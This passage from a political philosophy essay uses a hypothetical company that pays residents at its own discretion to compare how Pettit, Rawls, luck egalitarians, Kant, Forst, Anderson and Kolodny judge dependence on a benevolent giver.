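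### An employer who pays fairly by choice

Suppose a warehouse is the only large employer in a remote valley. Similar work earns $40,000 in places where several firms compete for workers. Moving away is expensive, so the warehouse's owner could pay $30,000 and keep most of her staff, but she pays $40,000 because she thinks it is fair. In a second valley, workers earn the same $40,000 because any firm that offered less would lose them.

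The worst-off workers have the same income in both valleys, and the same expectations if the owner is reliable enough. Someone who looked only at incomes would have to call the two situations equally just. Pettit would not, because in the first valley $10,000 of every worker's pay depends on what the owner wants.

For Rawls, a wage is just when it results from a reasonably competitive market within a just basic structure, and no amount is just independently of that process. Part of his answer, then, is that the owner is not paying a just wage, because the owner has only matched the amount that process would produce. The same is true of the company in the main example.

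He also describes institutions that would reduce the owner's power. One branch of his model government keeps markets competitive and prevents firms from gaining unreasonable market power. When competition works, a firm takes the going wage as given and has hardly any discretion over it. Another branch guarantees a social minimum, for example through a graded income supplement. If the minimum is $25,000, a worker fired for annoying the owner loses $15,000 a year, which is painful but leaves her far from destitute.

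These institutions cover most of what republicans want, but Rawls does not count market power as unreasonable if nobody could make the market more competitive without sacrificing efficiency or ignoring the facts of geography. The owner of the only warehouse in a remote valley has this kind of power, and a company that runs all the machines because one large operator is cheaper than ten small ones might have it too. Rawls says elsewhere that the inevitable departures from perfect competition are "not especially worrisome", since efficiency has low priority in his theory. That is sensible as a point about waste, but it overlooks the worker who has to consider her employer's moods.

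The guaranteed minimum helps her more. Rawls wants it set as high as will benefit the worst-off group in the long run, so in a rich society the worker might be able to leave her job without much hardship. She would then have little reason to fawn, which is all that Pettit's eyeball test requires. But her independence would depend on the level of the minimum. If the most productive feasible economy paid people mainly through discretionary wages and had only a small guaranteed minimum, it might best satisfy the difference principle.

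A defender of Rawls can reply that the principle applies to authority as well as to money. The owner's power over wages is a primary good that she has and the workers lack, so it must benefit them or be removed. This is a good reply, and Pettit's objection, as Moen reports it, does not answer it. But the reply shows only that the power needs a justification, and higher pay could provide one.

### Moen's case that the two sides agree

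Moen argues that the whole dispute between Pettit and Rawls is verbal. He borrows a method from the philosopher David Chalmers for telling verbal disputes from real ones. We take a sentence that one side accepts and the other rejects, and ask both sides to restate what they mean without using the key term. For example, if two people disagree about whether a third person lied, we ask them to describe what she did without the word "lie". They may both think she said something false that she believed to be true, and disagree only about what counts as a lie.

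Moen starts with Pettit's demand that institutions make citizens free from domination, and replaces its terms one by one. The result is a demand for a state that gives everyone the resources and protection they need to exercise the basic liberties, and punishes anyone who stops them, while citizens stand ready to protest if it fails. He then does the same with Rawls's later theory, political liberalism, which Rawls designed to be acceptable to people with different religions and philosophies, and gets nearly the same result. Moen thinks the two theories also justify these institutions in the same way, by appealing to terms that people willing to live as equals could all accept.

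His best argument is against Pettit's claim that republican protection is more robust. Pettit concedes that no state can make interference impossible. It can only ensure that people do not interfere with impunity, which he proposes to do through laws, penalties and watchful citizens. Rawls proposes the same means, so it is hard to see where the extra protection comes from.

Moen also defends Rawls against the charge that he plays down the political liberties. Pettit cites Rawls's remark that these liberties are subordinate to the others. Moen shows that it comes from a discussion of passengers on a ship, who may sensibly leave the steering to a captain who knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. Rawls says the political liberties would be subordinate to the extent that government resembles this case, but adds that self-government is valuable for more than its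 results, in part because it strengthens people's sense of their own worth. On Rawls's view, then, even if the directors of a well-meaning company governed perfectly, they would still deprive the residents of the value of governing themselves.

Moen's argument largely succeeds as a defence of Rawls's view of the basic liberties, but it covers less than his paper's title might suggest. He compares Pettit's theory with the minimum that any version of political liberalism must contain, which is priority for the basic liberties and adequate means to use them, and he deliberately leaves out the difference principle. In the example from the previous section, both sides would insist on a floor of something like $25,000 a year by right. Their agreement on that floor does not settle who should get the $20 billion a year that the owners keep when the payment is $25,000 instead of $45,000.

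The difference principle does settle the division, at least in outline. Suppose the owners would let the machines decay unless they kept $5 billion of that money. They may keep the $5 billion, because the residents would be worse off in the long run if the machines decayed. Letting the owners keep the other $15 billion would not benefit the residents, so that money should go to the residents. Each would get another $15,000, raising the payment to $40,000. Rawls can therefore object to the division itself, which Southwood complained that Pettit could not do.

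Some philosophers think republicans need the difference principle to prevent domination. Moen cites Alan Thomas, who holds that this principle would make domination structurally impossible, and Andrés de Francisco, who suggests that people behind the veil would choose both of Rawls's principles even if they only wanted to minimise domination. Moen disagrees because he thinks the first principle is enough for non-domination. The valley example suggests that he is too confident. The workers there have every basic liberty on Rawls's list, including the vote, but they still have to keep the owner happy if the guaranteed minimum is low.

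### Where the objection still holds

Pettit's objection shows that Rawls needs a longer argument to condemn the company, not that he would approve of it. For Pettit, it is enough that the company can stop the payments at will. Rawls has to show that this power weakens the residents' votes or opportunities, or that it brings them too little in return. He can do this easily when the company controls nearly all income.

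Rawls has more trouble with smaller discretionary amounts. Suppose that residents have an enforceable right to $40,000 and own the machines together, but the managers may add up to $5,000 a year at their discretion, and manage better because they have this freedom. Rawls would judge the managers' authority by asking which combination of income and authority the worst-off residents would rationally prefer, and he admits that the answer depends on "intuitive estimates". Most people would probably take the extra money. Pettit could agree, since nobody has to grovel for a bonus she can do without. If the guaranteed part were $20,000 and the discretionary part $25,000, Pettit would have a clear reason to object, but Rawls would still have to rely on estimates.

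Rawls and Pettit differ most when the giver is outside the society. Rawls wrote his principles for the institutions of a single, more or less self-sufficient society. Fair value compares its citizens' political influence with one another's, and the difference principle compares their prospects. If a foreign company supplied most of a country's income at its discretion, the citizens might all be equally rich and have equal influence over their own government. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls declines to extend the difference principle across borders, and asks well-ordered peoples only to help burdened societies until they can run just or decent institutions themselves. He could say that such a country is not really self-sufficient and that its government should try to make it so, but his two principles give its citizens no claim against the company. Pettit's definition of domination is not limited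 to a single society, so on his account the foreign company dominates them just as a domestic one would.

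## Luck egalitarianism: justice as who ends up with what

Rawls did not think anyone could tell from the size of a payment whether it was just. Luck egalitarians think we can judge a distribution directly, as long as we know how far people's own choices explain the differences in it. In a passage that New Left Review quotes, G. A. Cohen, a founder of this view, wrote that his fundamental concern was "the pattern of benefits and burdens in society", rather than the basic structure or individual choices.

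Cohen and Richard Arneson, another founder of luck egalitarianism, propose standards that count against whoever controls the company, even if she never keeps more money than anyone else. So luck egalitarians may object to the company, though their focus on who ends up with what seems to favor it.

### Luck and choice

Turner's *John Stuart Mill on Luck and Distributive Justice* quotes Cohen's basic conviction that an inequality is unfair, and to that extent unjust, if no "choice or fault or desert" on the part of the people affected can vindicate it. Cohen allows, however, that other values may justify putting up with an unfair inequality.

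Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, says that egalitarians mainly want to stop exploitation and brute luck from affecting who has what. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of him. A person's bad luck is brute luck, a term Cohen takes from Ronald Dworkin, when it does not come from a gamble or risk he could have avoided. Luck egalitarians want the residents of our country to share the loss when one of them loses her savings in a flood she could neither foresee nor insure against, but not when she loses them at roulette.

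People who choose their disadvantages need not have done anything wrong. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, imagines two people who could live equally well with the same effort, but one devotes himself to saving whales and ends up with less of what he wants for himself. Nobody should criticise him for that, but he cannot ask the other person to make up the difference.

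### Equal amounts of what?

Equal incomes do not always leave people equally well off. In one of Arneson's examples, Smith and Jones have similar tastes and abilities, but Smith needs expensive crutches. If both get the same income, Smith spends most of his on crutches while Jones spends hers on what she wants to do.

One remedy is to equalise welfare, which can mean either enjoyment or the satisfaction of people's preferences. Smith would then get his crutches, but people would also have to pay for expensive tastes that their neighbours had cultivated. Dworkin's example is Louis, who has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as anyone else.

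Arneson avoids this result by equalising opportunity for welfare. He imagines each person at the start of adult life facing a tree of choices, where each choice leads to outcomes with various probabilities and each outcome leads to further choices. Two people have equal opportunity if the best paths through their trees offer the same expected welfare, the second-best paths do too, and so on. He then adjusts for differences in people's ability to find and follow the good paths. Louis had the same opportunities as everyone else and used them to acquire a taste for claret, so he has no claim. Arneson later withdrew the proposal in *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted* (1999), but it is still one of the most precise statements of what luck egalitarians might want.

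Cohen thinks welfare is too narrow a measure of equality. Tiny Tim is cheerful by nature, yet egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking how he feels. Cohen thinks resources are too narrow as well. He describes a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. The man lacks no ability, but egalitarians would still buy him the medicine that stops the pain. Cohen concludes that people should have equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare. He admits this is an untidy mixture and that he has no systematic way of comparing people's overall positions.

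Dworkin would compensate people for what they lack in abilities and possessions, but not for their tastes. Cohen replies with the example of Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Since Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can, Dworkin sees no inequality between them. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, because he thinks the important distinction is between what people are responsible for and what they are not.

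(David Miller has argued that Cohen's considered view was not luck egalitarian at all. Albertsen, in *The Luck Egalitarianism of G.A. Cohen*, defends the usual reading.)

So $60,000 each is a fair division only among people with similar needs. A resident who has to spend $12,000 a year on a wheelchair and its upkeep has a complaint about her share, and she would have the same complaint if she received the $60,000 by law.

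### The case for the company

To see how far a luck egalitarian could go in defending the company, we can set these complications aside. Suppose the residents all have the same needs and abilities, and a single owner controls the company and draws the same $60,000 as everyone else.

If the company pays a resident for fifty years without a break, her life could go much like that of a woman in another country where the law guarantees the same $60,000. The two women could have similar houses, send their children to similar schools and retire at the same age. If distributive justice is about how people's lives go, it is hard to see how one of them received an unfair share and the other a fair one.

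On the luck egalitarian view, a resident who complains of unfairness must also point to someone who is better off than she is for reasons neither of them chose. No other resident fits that description, and the possibility that the money will stop does not change that. If equal amounts of rain fell on every farm in a valley, no farmer would call his harvest an unfair share because the rain might fail next year. A republican will object that rain has no will, but this supports the luck egalitarian's point, since it suggests that the republican's complaint was never about the size of anyone's share.

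Cohen's text partly supports the argument. He stipulates that people have access to anything they actually have, although the word "access" might suggest that they need a secure claim to it. So each resident has access to $60,000. Arneson begins with an agency that holds a stock of goods and asks how it should divide them. He assumes that the goods are legitimately available for it to distribute, but he does not ask whether the recipients could hold the agency to its decisions. Rawls refused to treat justice as this kind of allocation problem.

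Control of the machines still matters, because an owner who answers to nobody may become mean or careless. Residents would be sensible to want a law before that happens. On this argument, though, their reason for wanting it is to protect their future shares, and its absence does not make their current shares unjust.

Luck egalitarians can also object to distributions that the other theorists struggled to condemn. They can call the inherited gap between $65,000 and $25,000 unjust without having to show that it threatens anyone's freedom. They can also call it unfair for the owners to keep the $5 billion a year that Rawls would allow them as an incentive, even if the money is worth paying, because nothing the residents did explains why they own no machines.

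The defence holds if we compare the residents only with one another, but it is harder to sustain once we compare them with the owner.

### Living with the risk

Arneson's trees include things that might go wrong, so a resident's prospects are worse than they would appear from her bank balance. Some of her branches include a year in which the company stops paying. But every resident's tree contains the same branches, so the risk makes them all worse off by the same amount. That is a reason to regret the risk, but not yet to call it unfair. Nor can we decide on grounds of equality alone whether to prefer $60,000 each from the company or $45,000 each by law, since the residents are equal under both arrangements.

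The risk becomes unfair if it is worse for some residents than for others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will pay nothing next year. If that happened, a resident of thirty could move abroad and earn $35,000, while a resident of sixty would find no work. The younger resident's expected income is therefore $57,500 and the older one's is $54,000, though neither chose their age. A luck egalitarian should object to this difference. The company could remove it by paying the older resident about $3,900 more while the payments last, but that would be an odd remedy for insecurity, since it would give him more income that depends on the owner's goodwill.

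Fear is also a disadvantage. John Stuart Mill, whom Turner reads as partly a luck egalitarian, thought society could spare even people who cannot support themselves from physical suffering "or the dread of it". Cohen notes that some people feel the cold more than others and need more fuel to be comfortable. Similarly, residents who cannot help worrying might be owed more than calm ones. But people who have grown up under the company may not worry at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem that deprived people often lower their expectations until they report being as satisfied as everyone else.

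Arneson has a partial answer, because he measures welfare by the preferences people would have after calm deliberation with full information. That answer covers a resident who has never thought about what the owner could do. But another resident may have studied the company for years, concluded that it will almost certainly keep paying, and reasonably stopped worrying. The insecurity reduces her welfare very little, so an objection based on her prospects is weak.

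### What the owner could have had

Luck egalitarians have a much better objection if they compare the residents with the owner. With a million residents, the company pays out $60 billion a year. The owner takes $60,000 of it, but she could stop the payments tomorrow and keep the rest.

In a 1995 postscript, Arneson restates his test in terms of the welfare each person could expect with perfect prudence, meaning if she looked after her own interests as well as possible. The owner could expect a fortune, and no resident has a comparable option. The owner is in the same position as the man who saves whales. Her income is modest because of what she chose to do with her opportunities, which were far greater than the residents'.

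Cohen's principle has the same implication. He wants equal access to advantage rather than equal advantage, and he says people's advantages can be "unjustly equal" when their access is unequal. So the owner does not make her position fair by paying herself the same as everyone else. Luck egalitarians turned to opportunities to avoid subsidizing expensive tastes like Louis's for claret. As an unintended result, they must also count power that nobody uses. Someone who wanted only equal welfare would not object to such power as long as people ended up equally well off.

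The strength of the complaint depends on how the owner acquired the machines. If she inherited them, her advantage over the residents is a matter of luck. Turner reports that Mill wanted to limit what anyone could acquire by "the mere favour of others", and a heavy inheritance tax would have prevented her position from arising. But suppose every resident once owned an equal share of the machines, and all except the owner freely sold theirs at a good price and spent the money. The inequality would then reflect their choices. Unless she took unfair advantage of them, a luck egalitarian cannot object on their behalf, though he can still object on behalf of their children. Republicans would object just as strongly as before, because the sellers live at the owner's mercy even if their own choices helped put them there.

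### Is power just one more good?

A luck egalitarian can treat the owner's power as something valuable that she has and the residents lack. This captures part of the problem but leaves out the part that most concerns people who live under such power.

Suppose a law limits the owner's personal income to $60,000 and forbids her to accept favours, but lets her decide each month who else gets paid. She can no longer make herself rich, so most of the inequality in access is gone. She is still safer than the residents, and she may value the chance to shape the country, which Cohen's loose notion of advantage could include. Yet the residents depend on her as much as before, and any who want to criticise her have the same reason to keep quiet.

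Cohen's use of the word "advantage" helps to explain why his theory misses this. He points out that people often use the word to mean an advantage over somebody else, but in his sense something can be an advantage to a person without putting her ahead of anyone. We can therefore count the owner's power as an advantage by asking what it does for her, without asking what it does to the residents.

Giving everyone an equal opportunity to hold the power would not help either. The residents could run a lottery each year to decide who controls the payments. Everyone would have the same one-in-a-million chance, but 999,999 people would still be at the mercy of one. If power were just another good, a fair lottery would be a reasonable way to allocate it when it could not be divided, as it is for a single donated kidney.

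Compensating the residents with money raises a similar difficulty. If power is one advantage among others, a large enough payment should make up for having less of it. The residents might receive $70,000 each while the owner received $20,000. Perhaps some such figures would offset the difference in power, though Cohen gives no way to calculate them. But the higher payment would give the residents more to lose by offending the owner.

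Arneson comes closest to the problem in discussing what Dworkin called the slavery of the talented. If people's talents count as resources and all resources are divided equally, each of *N* people owns a 1/*N* share of everyone's talents and can dictate how others use them for part of the time. A surgeon's time is worth a lot, so she has to pay a lot to buy back her freedom, while someone with no marketable skills pays little. Arneson objects that this leaves the surgeon with worse prospects for welfare. She has a strong desire to control her own labour, which she did not choose, and her talent makes that desire expensive to satisfy.

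That is a good objection to equalising resources in this way, but it explains the surgeon's complaint by what she happens to want. Arneson accepts that a person could in principle care no more about what happened to her own body than to other people's. Such a person would lose no welfare when others directed her work. A republican would say that they still dominated her, and this explanation seems better, because we can usually decide whether others may own a person's time without finding out how much she minds taking orders.

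A luck egalitarian can reply that power over other people is a special good that nobody should be able to trade for money. Cohen agrees with Rawls that the pleasure of subjecting others to a lesser liberty has no claim on us, so his view would not require compensating the owner for losing it. This reply deals with the higher payments but not the lottery. To explain why the residents should abolish the power instead of taking turns with it, a luck egalitarian has to say that it is bad to be under somebody's power, not only that it is unfair to have less power than somebody else.

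### Fair shares and other values

Luck egalitarians can say this because they need not think that fair shares are all that matters. Cohen distinguishes a strong demand for equality, that people should be as equal as possible, from a weak one, that they should be as equal as other values allow, and he defends only the weak one. His examples of competing values include family life and the upkeep of cathedrals. He also mentions privacy, and imagines an official from a Ministry of Equality calling to ask whether someone is unusually happy today. Arneson likewise calls distributive equality one of several values we cherish. He adds that we do not trust governments with the authority to collect all the information his principle requires, because they might abuse it. He therefore already lets a worry about power limit the pursuit of fair shares.

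A pluralist of this kind can say that the residents have fair shares compared with one another, but that the arrangement is still wrong because it leaves them at the owner's mercy. The republican calls the same thing unjust, so the disagreement may be only about the word. The word could matter in practice if residents may use the law only to enforce justice. But governments already compel people for other reasons, as when they require factories to fit fire escapes, so a pluralist can support a law that secures the payments. She might also say that domination is a separate kind of injustice, unrelated to distribution. The more serious weakness is that Cohen and Arneson do not say how much avoiding domination should count.

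Elizabeth Anderson, a relational egalitarian and the best-known critic of luck egalitarianism, thinks it misses the point of equality. In a 1999 article, quoted in Malleson's *Reconceptualizing Equality* (2017), she says egalitarians seek to abolish relationships in which "some people dominate, exploit, marginalize, demean, and inflict violence upon others". The lottery supports her criticism because it gives everyone equal chances but leaves nearly everyone subordinate to the winner.

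Anderson also objects to the judgments that luck egalitarians would have to make about people. As Turner explains, hardworking people who took reasonable risks and failed might have to submit to public scrutiny of their failures before they got any help. This is a particular problem when the giver has discretion. To divide its money fairly by Cohen's standard, the company would have to ask whether each poor resident could have avoided his poverty and whether he could overcome it now. The officials who answered these questions would have a power over him that a flat payment avoids, so the company could easily dominate people more by trying to make its distribution fairer.

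Turner notes that luck egalitarians have replied to Anderson's challenge by arguing that distributive justice is not the only relevant consideration. In *Equality*, Arneson separates equality of democratic citizenship, which includes free expression and the vote, from equality of condition. A person can want both, as Mill apparently did. He repeatedly condemned the part luck plays in people's fortunes, but he also wanted the necessities of life secured "by a legal provision", whatever choices the recipients had made. Turner thinks Mill's concern for equal relations was more fundamental than his concern about luck, and limited it.

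The pluralist reply convincingly answers the relational claim that shares matter only because they affect people's standing, since the inherited gap looks unfair even among people who can all stand as equals. But pluralists also concede that a full account of the company must explain what people need to be able to expect from one another to stand as equals, which Cohen's and Arneson's principles do not explain.

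## Views that judge the relation between giver and recipient

Immanuel Kant, Rainer Forst, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny ask what people may demand of one another before they ask how much each person should have. None of them would call the company's arrangement just, but they object to different things about it, so a reform that satisfied one of them might not satisfy the others.

### Kant on independence

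In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that people have only one innate right, freedom. He defines freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice, so far as it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. This right includes a kind of equality, since others may not bind a person to more than she could bind them to in return. It also includes being one's own master.

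Kant does not infer that people have a right to one another's help. He says that right concerns how one person's actions fit with another's freedom, not what people merely wish for, which is a matter for kindness. A right also carries the authority to compel, so a creditor with a right to repayment may use outside force to get it and need not rely on the debtor's conscience. Nobody can force the company to pay the residents anything, so in this sense they have no right to their $60,000. On the argument so far, the company also has not wronged them by staying free to stop paying.

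In *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, Mikalsen (2025) defends a reading of Kant on which the state is at fault if it leaves the poor dependent on owners. Ernest Weinrib, Helga Varden and Arthur Ripstein developed the argument. Kant thinks a state exists so that people can deal with one another without anyone being at the mercy of anyone else's choice. For this it has to enforce property rights. But once it does, some people may acquire a great deal and others may end up with nothing, even if every transaction was legitimate. People with nothing cannot lawfully use what they need unless an owner lets them, and the police will side with the owner. A state that leaves them in this position has created the dependence it was supposed to prevent, so it must tax the owners and provide for the poor.

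The residents are not poor while the payments last, but the law gives them no more access to what they need than it gives the poor. Mikalsen says that depending on charity means depending on the goodwill of others. The $60,000 a year is still charity if the company may stop it. A Kantian would direct the complaint at the legislature, which protects the company's machines but guarantees the residents nothing. Unlike a private owner, the state violates people's rights if it ignores their needs.

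Luke Davies objects that poor people are still free to use what little they have, so they are not like slaves. He contrasts them with people who own no land in a country where all the land is private, and so cannot stand anywhere without permission. Mikalsen replies that the poor and the landless need not be alike in every respect, since neither can stay independent for long. The reply is stronger for the residents than for most poor people. If the company owns the land and housing as well as the machines, the residents are in almost exactly the position of the landless.

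Bo Fang objects that Kant's idea of right is purely formal. On Fang's reading, right concerns whether anyone coerces anyone, and a person's bank balance is just a fact about her circumstances. But her bank balance depends on who owns what, which the state decides and enforces. Fang's argument would work better for circumstances the state doesn't create, such as a drought.

Kant tolerated more dependence than this argument allows. He wrote that equality before the law is consistent with great inequality of possessions and the hierarchies it brings. He also said that people who depend on others, whom he classed as "passive" citizens, are no less free and equal as human beings. Mikalsen thinks these remarks are compatible with a demanding duty to redistribute. Even if they are not, the argument from property does not depend on Kant having accepted all its implications.

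The argument supports a guaranteed minimum, and Kant's interpreters disagree about how far above it the state should go. Sarah Holtman thinks citizens also need the income and education to help make the laws. Mikalsen agrees that the state may do more than relieve poverty, and adds that it should reduce very large fortunes because they buy influence over legislation. On that view, a law paying everyone $45,000 would not be enough if the company could still outspend all the residents in politics.

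Mikalsen also contrasts Kant with Pettit, who treats non-domination as a good that institutions should promote. For Kant, independence limits what anyone may do in pursuit of any good. So a Kantian could not leave ten residents at an official's mercy to keep total domination down, though Lovett's principle supported doing so in the example of the town.

### Kind rulers and unpaid debts

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), imagines a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children. They rely on its judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on its kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. He calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because the subjects have no rights. (Kant had other uses for the word. As *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of his terms, explains, he also applied it to states where the same person makes the laws and carries them out.)

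Only part of this charge fits the company. It hands out cash and leaves people to decide how to be happy, so it is less paternal than a company that distributed food parcels and self-improvement books. Residents can refuse the cash or spend it as they like, unlike the patients in Mikalsen's example, whom a doctor treats without asking. The doctor wrongs those patients by drawing them into a purpose they did not choose, even if the treatment works. The residents do still rely on the company's kindness in wanting them to be well off, and a larger payment would not change that.

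Kant also doubted that help from the rich always counts as a gift. In a passage of *The Metaphysics of Morals* quoted in Forst's (2014) *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, he says that some people can afford to be beneficent mostly because an unjust government has favoured them, which is also why others need their help. He asks whether a rich man's help then deserves to be called beneficence. Loriaux, in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice*, takes him to mean that beneficence presupposes a baseline of justice. Loriaux adds that on Kant's view nobody can enforce a duty of beneficence, and that beneficence makes giver and recipient unequal in status. So if someone passes off a debt as a gift, nobody can make him pay it, and the recipient thanks him when he does.

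Suppose the government once gave the company public land and exclusive licences for nothing, and these favours account for two thirds of what the company now pays out. Then $40,000 of each resident's $60,000 is a debt and $20,000 is a gift. The company has paid the whole debt every year. But a creditor is entitled to compel payment and the residents cannot, so they lack something they are owed even when the company pays in full. Kant blames the government for the original injustice, and the obvious remedy is for the government to tax the company and pay the residents itself.

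Kant went further in his lectures on ethics. *Kant versus Classical Liberal Justice* (Cato Unbound, 2016) quotes him as saying that there would be no rich or poor if nobody had taken a larger share of the world's wealth than his neighbour, so that even charity pays a debt. The essay objects that Kant assumes one person's gain must be another's loss. This is a fair criticism of the lectures, since a company that builds new machines need not have taken them from anyone. Kant is more careful in his published remark, where he blames unjust favours and says only that these are usually the explanation.

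Whether the company owes the residents anything therefore depends on its history. If the residents once owned the machines and sold them at a fair price, there may be no debt. The argument from independence applies even if every sale was legitimate. So it is the better Kantian argument against discretionary benefits in general, while the argument from debt is useful against companies whose wealth came from unjust favours.

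### Forst's two pictures

Forst, a German political theorist who draws heavily on Kant, thinks philosophers have trouble seeing past a misleading picture of justice. In "Two Pictures of Justice", he illustrates it with a mother dividing a cake among her children. Philosophers argue about whether she should cut equal slices or allow for need and merit, but they seldom ask how the cake was made, or who gets to play the mother, which Forst considers the primary question of justice. In his own picture, the person who most clearly suffers injustice is the one who does not count when others decide how to produce and allocate goods, whether or not she also lacks them.

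Forst imagines a great Leviathan (Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state) that hands out manna. Hungry people would be better off, but he says this would have little to do with justice. Likewise, a dictatorship that met everyone's basic needs might be better in some ways than a destitute democracy, but it would not be more just. The company closely resembles this Leviathan, and it too hands out an all-purpose good.

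Forst bases his view on what he calls a right to justification, which means that nobody should have to live under social or political arrangements that others cannot adequately justify to them. A justification must be reciprocal, meaning that people may not claim for themselves what they deny to others, or assume that others share their interests and values. It must also be general, meaning that everyone affected must be able to share the reasons. A society first needs institutions in which people can demand justifications and reject bad ones on equal terms. Forst calls this fundamental justice. If citizens then use those institutions well to decide who gets what, they achieve what he calls full justice.

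The company might try to meet this standard by publishing an annual report arguing that a binding promise would prevent it from investing in bad years and leave everyone poorer. Even if the argument is correct, Forst would not count the report as a justification, because one side may not decide alone that its reasons are good enough. The residents would need an effective way to reject those reasons.

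This also helps explain what was wrong with a lottery for control of the payments. Some egalitarians speak of power as a good that society should distribute fairly. Forst replies that power is not such a good, because it arises from how people recognise one another. Even a fair lottery would leave the losers with no say in what the winner did.

Forst can also object to the $20 billion a year that the owners keep under the $25,000 law, which they would have to justify to the residents who go without it. Borrowing from Rawls, he gives the worst-off a qualified veto over unequal arrangements, but he treats the veto as a rule for arguing about distributions, not as a distribution, so his theory does not produce a figure. If the $25,000 law and the $45,000 law would both survive a fair argument, Forst has no further objection to whichever one the residents choose.

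### Where Forst and Pettit part

Forst thinks citizens in Pettit's theory are too passive, because institutions shelter them from interference without their having to do anything. Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, replies that they mostly agree. He says it naturally falls to the people under a power to judge whether they have good reason to fear its holder, so the eyeball test already relies on their testimony. He adds that people are not secure if a benevolent elite can repeal the laws that protect them, so they must share equally in control over the lawmakers.

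The second half of this reply is convincing, but the first half creates a problem for Pettit. He also holds that people may live under domination without knowing it, and that a timid person may be afraid without good reason. People's testimony is therefore important but not conclusive evidence.

Pettit regards his disagreement with Forst about the word "arbitrary" as verbal. Forst calls power arbitrary when its holder cannot justify it to the people under it, while Pettit calls it arbitrary when its use depends on the holder's will. Pettit says they agree that such power is unjustifiable because it puts its holder in charge.

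Pettit suspects that he and Forst really disagree about democracy. Pettit thinks a democracy chooses certain protections because they make people secure against one another. He thinks Forst may instead believe that they count as protections because a democracy chose them. Suppose that after a full and fair debate, 70% of the residents vote against the $45,000 law because they would rather have $60,000 from the company. Pettit can say that they are mistaken and still dominated. Forst will find this harder to say if he holds the view Pettit attributes to him.

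But Forst can answer that the residents may not vote away the institutions that let them argue as equals, and that they will hardly be the company's equals in next year's debate if it can cut off their income first. If they could instead pass the law at any time, and the company could do nothing to punish them for it, the company would have discretion because the residents had lent it, like the friend who holds the key to the drinks cupboard. Both Forst and Pettit could accept that.

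### Anderson: enough to stand as an equal

Anderson calls her alternative to luck egalitarianism democratic equality. As Diethelm (2023) explains in *Neo-Republican Justice vs. Relational Egalitarianism*, it is mainly about the relationships within which people distribute goods. On this view, everyone should have the capabilities they need to avoid or escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, which may require more than money. Diethelm counts domination as a form of oppression, along with exploitation, marginalization, violence and cultural imperialism. He adapts this list from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who lists powerlessness instead of domination.

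On this view, people's shares matter because of what they make possible. If one resident has $45,000 and another has $50,000, and both can vote, speak up in public and leave a bad job, the $5,000 difference is not in itself a reason for complaint. But equal shares may not be enough. A resident who spends $12,000 a year on her wheelchair might need $57,000 to do what her neighbour does with $45,000. Anderson cares more about whether she can take part as an equal than whether their incomes match. No one has to investigate whether her disability was her own fault.

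The company's payments do a great deal of good by this standard. With $60,000 a year, a resident can leave a violent husband, turn down a humiliating job or move away from a landlord who harasses her. But the money cannot free her from the company itself, which may stop paying her if she offends it, and she would then lose her means of escaping the others too.

A legal right to the money would solve that problem but might leave others. The machines produce nearly everything, so many residents may have no part in the country's economic life except as recipients. Young called this kind of exclusion marginalization, and a secure income does not prevent it. In discussing Rawls, Forst similarly says that just institutions should not create groups that stay outside the system of cooperation and live permanently on transfers.

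Diethelm concludes that freedom from domination, as Pettit defines it, would not be enough for Anderson, because it would end oppressive relationships without securing equality of opportunity. Suppose every resident has an enforceable $45,000, and strict laws and independent courts control the company's directors, but the founder's relatives always get the directors' jobs. Pettit can require the state to limit what directors may do and to give everyone an adequate range of opportunities, but he has no clear reason to insist that everyone have the same chance of becoming a director. Anderson does have such a reason if Diethelm is right that equality of opportunity is part of relating as equals. She could also object to the inherited gap between $65,000 and $25,000 if the extra money buys some children better schools and careers, but not to the difference in money alone.

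Standing as equals may also require less than republicans want. Diethelm reports an argument by Schmidt that people can dominate each other without being unequal. On this view, if the residents could wreck the machines as easily as the company could stop the payments, the two sides would be equals, though both would live under a threat. Other relational egalitarians dispute this argument.

### Kolodny's claim against inferiority

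Philosophers have written a great deal about social equality since Anderson's article, but it remains difficult to specify what social equality is and why it matters, according to a 2024 review of *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Kolodny answers that everyone has a claim against inferiority, meaning subordination to another person. In a short account of his 2023 book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) argues that we need this claim, in addition to fair shares and natural rights, to make sense of many familiar political ideas.

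Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, considers common complaints and finds that neither rights against invasion nor interests in a better life fully explain them. He conjectures that a claim against inferiority to "another natural individual" explains what remains.

On Kolodny's theory, one person can be inferior to another by being under the other's power, by having less power over third parties than the other, or by getting less respect for no good reason. Republicans are mainly concerned with one person's power over another, so Kolodny's theory covers more cases. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a society in which drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to black ones. A driver who passes a hitchhiker by has not interfered with the hitchhiker's choices, but Kolodny still counts this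 as a hierarchy because white people can get something from drivers that black people cannot.

On Kolodny's account, as Pettit presents it, an inequality of power becomes subordination only if the people involved register it in one of three ways. The stronger party may exercise the power, or she may endorse it, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate her. Or the weaker party may submit to it, which includes worrying about how the stronger party might use it and feeling grateful that she has used it kindly. So a resident who writes to thank the company's founder for another year of payments is submitting to her, even if the letter is sincere and the founder never asked for it.

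Kolodny does not object to every hierarchy. In *Relations of Inferiority*, Icardi gives the example of a student, who may be inferior to a teacher without having any complaint. Kolodny says it tempers such relations if the inequality is brief, if it covers only a few matters, or if the weaker party can easily leave. The student, for example, goes home in the afternoon, and the teacher has no say over her life there. Egalitarian rules also temper such relations, as does a deeper equality between the people involved.

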